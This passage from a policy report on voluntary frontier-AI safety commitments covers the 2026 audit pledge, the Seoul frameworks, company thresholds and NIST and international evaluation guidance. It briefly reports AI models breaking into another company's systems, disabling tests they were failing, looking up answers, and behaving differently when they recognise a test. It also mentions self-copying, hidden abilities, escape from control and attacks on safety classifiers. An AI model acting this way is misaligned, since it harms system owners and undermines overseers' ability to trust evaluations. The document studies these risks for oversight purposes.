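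Opinions differed on how much the agreement had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the agreement as making industry self-regulation Washington's official answer to the incidents.

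Two months later, on 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of the agreement's main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December. They have until 31 January 2027 to establish minimum oversight standards, a date that Sputnik International's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) attributes to the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they also set January dates for board reviews. The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI.

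None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so the only follow-through by then was a timetable. The timetable still makes the pledge easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which set no deadlines. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask whether each company has an auditor.

### The 2026 text against the three recommendations

The Joint Commitment is more precise than its predecessor about who should check a company's work, but not about what the company must achieve. The auditor asks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to block half of all requests for help with a weapon, and it does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended. The British list of 2023 had the same weakness. The standards due in January could fix this if they set minimum levels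 of performance.

The agreement also leaves "independent" undefined. It does not rule out an auditor that depends on one AI company for most of its income and so has a reason to be lenient with that company.

The 2026 text is better targeted than the 2023 one. It has only six signatories, addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and drops subjects such as climate research and watermarks. But every company makes the same four promises, including Nvidia, whose main business is selling the chips that the others use.

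The text falls short on public verification. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditors' findings. The signatories say the system will give the public confidence, but the public would have to trust it without seeing the results. The 2023 commitments at least included a promise to publish safety evaluations.

An auditor inside the company could still discover far more than researchers searching its website. Under the 2026 agreement, Alder, the hypothetical company that gave its testers two days with an old model, might well have to explain that choice to its directors, but its customers might never hear about it. A published summary of each audit, with sensitive details removed, would keep most of the benefit and let outsiders check that the audit took place.

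### Government review before release

None of the four layers gives the government a role in deciding whether a model is ready for release. In mid-2026, the administration was drafting a separate voluntary framework under which officials would evaluate advanced models before the public could use them. According to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), a final version was close by 29 July, but three basic questions remained open.

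It was unclear what would count as a frontier model, how the review would work, and whether the framework would really be voluntary. A company would know in advance whether it had to submit a model if the threshold were based on computing power, but would need to run tests first if it were based on ability. The value of the review depends on how long officials have, whether they can test the model without its safeguards, and what happens if they find something dangerous. A company that sells to the government, or fears new rules from it, may not feel free to refuse.

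It is unclear whether the administration has since settled these questions. By September, American agencies were reviewing some models before release, and that month the White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers until those reviews were over. This does not show that the framework was final, because CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with five developers and officials could examine models without the framework.

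### The case for and against pledges

Companies can make pledges quickly. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems, and by the end of September six companies had agreed to outside audits. Congress was deadlocked throughout this period, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on the technology.

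Johnson's complaint also supports the argument that pledges are flexible. Companies can try different methods and drop those that don't work, without waiting for a legislature to amend a law. Wang and colleagues add that companies can apply one set of voluntary practices across countries with different laws, and can aim for goals other than minimising their legal risk.

A voluntary text goes out of date as easily as a law if nobody revises it. The 2023 commitments changed little over all three rounds of signing, except in which models they covered. The regular meetings promised in 2026 are meant to prevent the text from going out of date, and the January standards will be an early sign of whether they do.

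One argument against pledges is that breaking them carries no penalty, so each company can decide how much of its promise to keep. A careful company also pays for audits and delays that a careless competitor can avoid. For this reason, Wang and colleagues expect voluntary measures to work least well when many companies have to act together. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the September signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

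Pledges can also make a law seem less urgent. The 2023 signatories presented their commitments as an interim measure until regulation, but more than three years later Congress has passed no equivalent law, and the president has responded to new incidents with another pledge. It's hard to know whether Congress would have acted without the pledges, since the deadlock has other causes.

OpenAI's record shows that a good score on a pledge can guarantee little. The company scored highest in the study of the 2023 commitments. On the day Brockman signed the new agreement, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. The study covered documents only up to 2024, so the newspaper's report does not prove its scores wrong. But the employees who raised concerns had to rely on executives to act, and the 2023 commitments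 gave nobody outside the company the power to intervene. Under the 2026 agreement, an auditor could take such a warning to the board, but the company would still decide what to do about it.

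## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies wrote

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted as the successor to the Bletchley meeting. Four more joined later. Like the pledges to the White House, the commitments are not legally binding. But each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework by a set deadline, the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, while most of the others had to start from scratch.

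### What the signatories promised

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four describe how a company should decide whether to go ahead with a model:

1. Assess the model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it. Explain how it chose them and give examples.
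3. Describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

The other paragraphs cover research, staffing and openness. Signatories also reaffirmed a list of "current best practices", including red-teaming and watermarks, that closely follows the 2023 White House commitments.

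The promise not to proceed is stronger than anything in the White House pledges. However, as with the British list of 2023, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. It should take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It must explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

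The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed at the end of the summit to work on shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The companies had nine months to meet their deadline and wrote their own thresholds.

### The UK institute's guidance

In November 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited about 100 people from the signatories and from research groups to a two-day conference near San Francisco. AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* lists the questions it sent them, including who should set thresholds, whether thresholds should depend only on what a model can do, and how current evaluations might miss a risk. AISI also invited companies to bring their drafts for comment.

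The institute's guidance followed on 5 February 2025. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, summarised what companies, governments and researchers then thought about writing an effective framework. They grouped the practices into three areas:

- *Risk identification and assessment:* which severe risks the company looks for, and how it judges whether a model poses them.
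- *Risk mitigation:* what the company does to reduce those risks.
- *Governance:* who makes the decisions, and who checks that the company follows its framework.

They offered the paper as a starting point for discussion, since frameworks were new and changing fast. The paper appeared too late to influence most first drafts, although companies that attended the conference may already have heard much of the paper's content there. Meta had published its framework two days earlier and Microsoft published three days later, according to the dates in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*.

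### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework as of December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
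| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published none | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Three of the six companies that published no framework are Chinese (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu).

A missing framework is unusually easy to confirm, because companies pledged to publish one by a known date. A company could still reply that the commitments cover only frontier models and that it doesn't make any. It might also have a framework that the public can't read, since companies that sign the EU code must send theirs to the AI Office.

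### What the frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks on nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of a deployed model | 12 | |
| Oversight of how the company applies the framework | 12 | |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
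| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| When or how often to run evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The six frameworks that include all nine elements are those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only these six set conditions for halting both development and deployment, although every signatory had promised in Seoul to stop either one if necessary. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague condition counts as much as a precise one.

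The Seoul commitments are about intolerable risk, but most companies set thresholds for capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that capability is an indirect proxy for risk, though a closer one than the amount of computing power used in training.

Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover AI that speeds up AI research. Their thresholds differ. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level includes help that lets someone with a science degree make a known weapon or lets an expert make a new one. Google DeepMind considers how much extra harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI.

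These baselines matter because if a company compared each new model with last year's models, every release could look like a small step, even if ten such steps added up to a great deal of help. OpenAI prevents this by using a fixed date for its baseline.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, shows how the parts of a framework are meant to connect. It has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. This example follows the threshold for known weapons.

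A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic doesn't define "significantly" or "serious" with numbers.

The policy does not specify a test or pass mark. According to METR, the company assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, by running trials of how much the model helped novices, testing whether it could carry out steps towards acquiring a pathogen, and giving it a public set of laboratory questions.

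Such tests soon became inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now pass most of the quick ones, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is different from making something work in a laboratory. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are already available by the time such studies finish.

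**The decision.** Anthropic treats an unclear result as a reason to act, so it switched on its stricter protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025.

Anthropic's safeguards include *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Biologists with a legitimate need can get an exemption through controlled access. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it guards the model's weights because a thief could run a stolen model without any classifiers.

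In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding as many ways around its classifiers as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October with an automated attack system, based on a comparison with the programme's results from April to September. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

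An outsider can follow this chain quite far. The weak point is still the loosely worded threshold, which Anderson-Samways and colleagues had criticised in the 2023 policy. The loose wording mattered little in this case because Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it would matter much more if the safeguards were expensive enough to delay a launch.

### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the 2025 versions of the twelve frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries. They gave a score, a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

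The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best framework on every criterion. They call this the peer ceiling.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and working out how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk to accept and measuring against it | 17% | 39% |
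| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

A company could score at most 54% overall using only ideas that companies have already published. That is three times the median score and 20 points above Anthropic's, which is the highest.

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on plans to discover dangers that nobody has listed yet, and all of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they accept. The researchers also looked for safeguards against a model escaping human control, but most companies described open research questions instead. Seven companies had no role for internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail.

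The researchers' main complaint is that many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points where a company would have to make a costly decision. Suppose a model fails a safety test a week before launch. If the framework includes the commitment "we will pause deployment", an outsider can check whether the company follows it. If the wording is "we may consider pausing deployment", the company keeps its word whether it pauses, launches on time or never discusses the matter. The same is true when a framework doesn't make clear who makes the final decision.

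Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company allows itself to release a model as dangerous as the most dangerous one already on the market, a single careless release raises the limit on acceptable risk for all of them.

The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involved some subjective judgement and covered only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it.

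### Is the field too young for numbers?

The usual reply to such criticism is that nobody yet knows how to do better. The SaferAI researchers themselves accept that low scores may be natural in a field this new, whereas aviation and nuclear power have had decades of practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, attributes part of the difficulty to rapid changes in the technology, which prevent a stable scientific consensus. Microsoft deliberately uses descriptions instead of numbers to stay flexible as understanding of the risks develops.

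A simple calculation shows how hard it would be to use a numerical risk threshold. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year. If a model doubles each group's chances, it adds another 0.01. A company might learn something about how much its model raises those chances from trials with volunteers. But it doesn't know how many groups are trying or how likely they are to succeed without the model, and an error by a factor of 100 in either figure would make the result wrong by the same factor.

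A company can avoid this problem by defining its thresholds with test scores, as xAI and Magic largely do. Outsiders can then tell exactly when a model crosses a threshold. But the threshold may be in the wrong place if a high score on a set of questions is poor evidence of what the model would let someone do.

The reply is therefore convincing about risk estimates, but it does much less to explain why so few companies describe a risk officer or an auditor, or state who can stop a launch. These steps don't depend on progress in AI research, and other industries have taken them for a long time. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is also widest in governance, at 55 percentage points.

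### How companies changed their promises

The Seoul signatories kept the right to change their approach, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. SaferAI found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. If a company keeps no change log, outsiders can hardly tell whether it has made a sensible correction or backed away from a commitment.

**OpenAI** revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new version still requires strong safeguards for dangerous models, so the main loosening is the exception for when a rival has released a similar model. OpenAI also stopped evaluating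 models' ability to persuade under the framework, and planned to deal with political misuse through its terms of service. It added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them. Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about persuasion, and its September 2025 framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation.

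In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic made a smaller change, removing sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to stop. The company reasoned that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many users getting past the classifiers than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

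Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

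Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the security it had envisaged for later models might be impossible without state help. It also argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two about models that can largely automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay the model until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which may be the most likely case. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly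 consider" a pause.

The policy also adds new duties, including a Risk Report every three to six months in which Anthropic sets out the remaining danger and why it thinks the benefits justify it. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed these reports, although they rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

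These revisions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised not to proceed if they couldn't keep risk below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. A critic can therefore argue that both companies abandoned the central promise. The companies can respond that the same text lets them revise their approach, and both published their changes and reasons, as it requires.

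### When a model reaches the threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of the few with a number. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, if a normal year multiplies a measure of progress by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81, as much as two normal years. Applying the threshold still requires judgement, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026 and admitted that it had been hard to apply.

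In November, the company decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from a filing to investors, that the company based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, contains the opposite finding about that model. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the research. Someone who read only the card would not have learned of the company's decision.

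The decision's consequences are also unclear. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold as a company but none of its existing models has, it could argue that this duty hasn't begun.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had dropped its unconditional promise to pause nine months earlier. Its policy allows a pause at any time, so it is difficult to know how much the framework influenced the decision.

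Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after its models broke into Hugging Face, and added monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20%. In September, OpenAI made Astra the first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level at which the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any major reinforcement learning run.

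### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's name for a system card). Google published a short card on 16 April and a more detailed version on 28 April. Critics complained that the first card didn't mention Google's safety framework, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had come near any of the framework's thresholds.

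Google said the March release was experimental and that full documentation would come with general availability, but the public could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

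Both sides had some support in the text. Signatories promised to assess a model before deploying it and to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but the text sets no date for publishing the results. Google may have done every test on time, but nobody outside the company could check for the first three weeks, when a warning would have been most useful. A rule requiring companies to publish the model card on the day the public first gets access, whatever they call the release, would have settled the argument.

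### Do the frameworks reduce risk?

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 counted twelve companies that had published or updated frameworks in the previous year. It found little evidence about how well such measures work in practice.

It is hard to tell whether the frameworks reduce harm, partly because the harms they address are rare. One would expect a year without a biological attack under a good framework, a bad one or none. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, since those with detailed frameworks also tend to have larger safety teams, and any difference in outcomes might be due to the teams.

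The evidence about companies' decisions is more promising. One of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a main goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because they couldn't train a more capable model without them. Anthropic reports that it built better classifiers for biological weapons to comply with its own policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is a company's account of its own success, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. Outsiders could judge such claims better if companies published which launches their frameworks had delayed or changed, and the test result that caused each change or delay.

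## Government templates for testing models and reporting results

Safety frameworks commit companies to testing their models, but most don't specify how large a test should be, whom to compare the model with, or what to publish afterwards. Several governments have written separate guidance on these technical questions. Much of it began in the United States, and companies don't have to follow it.

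### The American guideline on misuse

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the most detailed early example, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), numbered AI 800-1. It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. "Dual-use" models are general-purpose models that could also give serious help with, for example, weapons or cyberattacks. The guideline covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

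The second draft has seven objectives, divided into 20 practices. For each practice it lists records that could show whether a company followed it.

| Objective | Practices | An example of a record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify possible misuse | 3 | How past risk predictions compared with what happened |
| 2. Plan to manage it | 2 | What the company will do if its safeguards prove inadequate |
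| 3. Protect the model from theft | 2 | Results of attempts to break into the company's systems |
| 4. Measure the risk | 2 | Each test's method, in enough detail to repeat it |
| 5. Reduce the risk before release | 3 | Why the company judged the remaining risk acceptable |
| 6. Monitor and respond | 5 | A promise not to sue researchers who report flaws in good faith |
| 7. Disclose | 3 | A public transparency report |

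A company would start by writing *threat profiles*. Each one describes who might misuse the model, what they want, how the model would help them and how this would cause harm. For example, a criminal gang might want to extort money from hospitals. It could use the model to find flaws in hospital software, and patients would suffer when the systems locked up.

The company would then test the abilities the gang needs. NIST recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. The cheap tests can show this only if they are easier than the real task. A model that can't spot an obvious flaw in ten lines of code is unlikely to be able to break into a hospital's network. But a model that fails a test harder than the break-in might still be able to help the gang.

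Attackers may also have more time than testers and discover new techniques after release. The draft therefore suggests a margin of safety between the risk a company estimates and the risk it accepts, with a larger margin when the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain.

### What changed after public comment

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The institute added an appendix on measuring risk and two long appendices that apply the guideline to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. It also added advice for cloud companies, app stores and others that handle models after the developer does, and tried to make the guideline more useful to developers who publish their models' weights. The AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open AI development,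 wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

The second draft puts more weight on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. This keeps a company from counting information that anyone can find in a library as a risk from its model. However, the draft includes existing AI models in the baseline of tools already available, so the baseline rises with every release. OpenAI avoids this by fixing its baseline for biology at 2021.

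The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the draft's changes but asked for five more, the first concerning risk thresholds. Like the British list of 2023, the draft lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate.

NIST does not appear to have finished the guideline. The second draft cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded five days after the draft was released. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no step after the second comment period closed in March 2025. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still describes the guideline as a draft that was active as of August 2025.

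### A new name and narrower guidance

In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, CAISI's duties include developing guidelines, helping industry write voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers.

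The centre was renamed again in 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its NIST page describes almost the same role. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "AI" with "SI", for "superintelligence". People who search for American guidance on "AI" may therefore miss the newest documents.

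The later guidance deals mostly with measurement.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk of misuse | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated tests of language models | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for test results | Published |
| SP 2400-801 | How much a model helps its users | Draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

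AI 800-3 treats a model's score on a particular set of questions as only an estimate of how it would do on similar ones. The researchers tested 22 models on three popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and analyzed the results with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. According to NIST, this method gave correct estimates of general accuracy and measured the uncertainty in those estimates more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

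NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the newest draft, which concerns *uplift*, the extra success people have at a task when they can use a model. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with only an internet search, and 30 of another 100 complete it with a model as well, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A company could also truthfully report that the model made success 1.5 times as likely, which sounds more alarming. Shared conventions would help because several companies' thresholds for biological weapons depend on uplift, and Anthropic's large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

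These drafts are public. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not compare it with NIST's advice.

### The International Network's first joint document

American drafts have also shaped international guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. NIST (2026) noted that the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflected many of CAISI's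 efforts, including its draft on automated tests.

The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), appeared in July and explicitly builds on that draft. It is written mainly for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software grades the answers. Many of its recommendations would also improve a developer's system card.

An evaluator should first write down why they are testing the model and what they want to measure, then choose a benchmark that measures it and still separates strong models from one another. If every leading model scores 98%, the benchmark does little to show which is more capable.

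The next step is *capability elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt on the same questions may end up with one that works only for those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups:

- *An exploratory set* of two to five questions, for first experiments.
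- *A tuning set*, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving the prompts and settings.
- *An evaluation set*, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator uses only for the final score.

With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 25 for the final score. If the model gets 20 of the 25 right, it scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. Keeping the tuning questions out of the final score helps avoid inflating it, but makes the result less precise because fewer questions count. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

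Evaluators should also keep complete logs and read some of them, because a total score can hide problems. A model may have looked up the answers online or disabled the part of a test that it was failing. It may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The Network recommends reporting any case in which a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model can recognise a test without saying so. Researchers are still working out how to measure that.

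The document excludes much of what matters most for severe risks, including tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and how likely a model is to misbehave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice and what an evaluator with little money should do first. According to the AI Security Institute, the members will focus particularly on agents next.

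Some members have published their own views on the remaining questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications, because people use applications rather than bare models. France's institute suggests that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision their results could change.

### Reports about companies and reports about models

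NIST suggested in AI 800-1 that companies align their transparency reports with existing promises, including the G7 code of conduct. The G7 governments agreed on this voluntary code of eleven actions in October 2023. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code. The questionnaire's seven sections range from identifying risks to marking AI-generated content. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to publish answers.

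The questionnaire has the same questions for every company, so readers can easily find what each one says about a topic such as outside testing. But companies answer largely in their own words and describe their practices in general. Two companies can both write that they use red-teaming even if one spends a day on it and the other spends two months. System cards give results for particular models, but not in a common format.

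Researchers have proposed several standard formats for reporting test results. One, STREAM, covers chemical and biological tests in system cards and similar documents. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It includes a three-page template and examples of good reporting, and outsiders can use it to grade cards on whether they give enough detail to judge how rigorous a test was.

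Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, point out that most such formats have remained proposals and that people rarely fill in extra forms. They built a tool that automatically assembles a record from existing databases of models, benchmarks and results. The tool also separates results that share a label. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. A reader who compared it with another model's score on a different MATH test could draw the wrong conclusion.

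The researchers applied the tool to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompt or model setting.
- Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers none.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
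- Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last two findings are most worrying together, because scores often change when someone else runs the test, and that very rarely happens. However, the figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. The tool also relies on its source databases, so a detail it counts as missing may still appear in a developer's own documents.

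### How to judge a single result

Alder, the hypothetical company that gave its outside testers two days with an old model, might write in its next system card, "The model answered 83% of our virology questions correctly, below our threshold of 88%." Despite the precise figures, a reader would need several more facts to judge whether this result is reassuring.

| Missing fact | How it could change the conclusion |
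|---|---|
| Number of questions | With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, which includes the threshold. With 1,000, it is about 81% to 85%. |
| Refusals | If the model refused 10 of 100 questions and Alder marked them wrong, it got 83 of the other 90 right, or 92%. |
| Human baseline | If virologists average 50%, the model knows more than they do about these questions. If they average 95%, it still makes mistakes that they would avoid. |
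| Elicitation | A score from one plain prompt may be much lower than a determined user could get with better prompts and search tools. |
| Origin of the threshold | If Alder chose 88% after seeing the result, staying below it means nothing. |
| Version tested | The score may come from an earlier, weaker model than the one Alder released. |

The first interval comes from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI safety institute wrote for the Network's series and the country's industry department, ISED, published. The institute wants almost every evaluation to include such an interval. It also wants evaluators to disclose any ties to the developer, which in Alder's case would mean stating that it evaluated its own model.

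Even with these facts, a reader would have to decide what the score implies about danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways companies connect test results to danger. They can show that a model is no more capable than an earlier one they judged safe. They can show that it lacks an ability without which the harm is unlikely, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work. Or they can simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model and measure the difference. Each method is more direct than the one before and usually more expensive.

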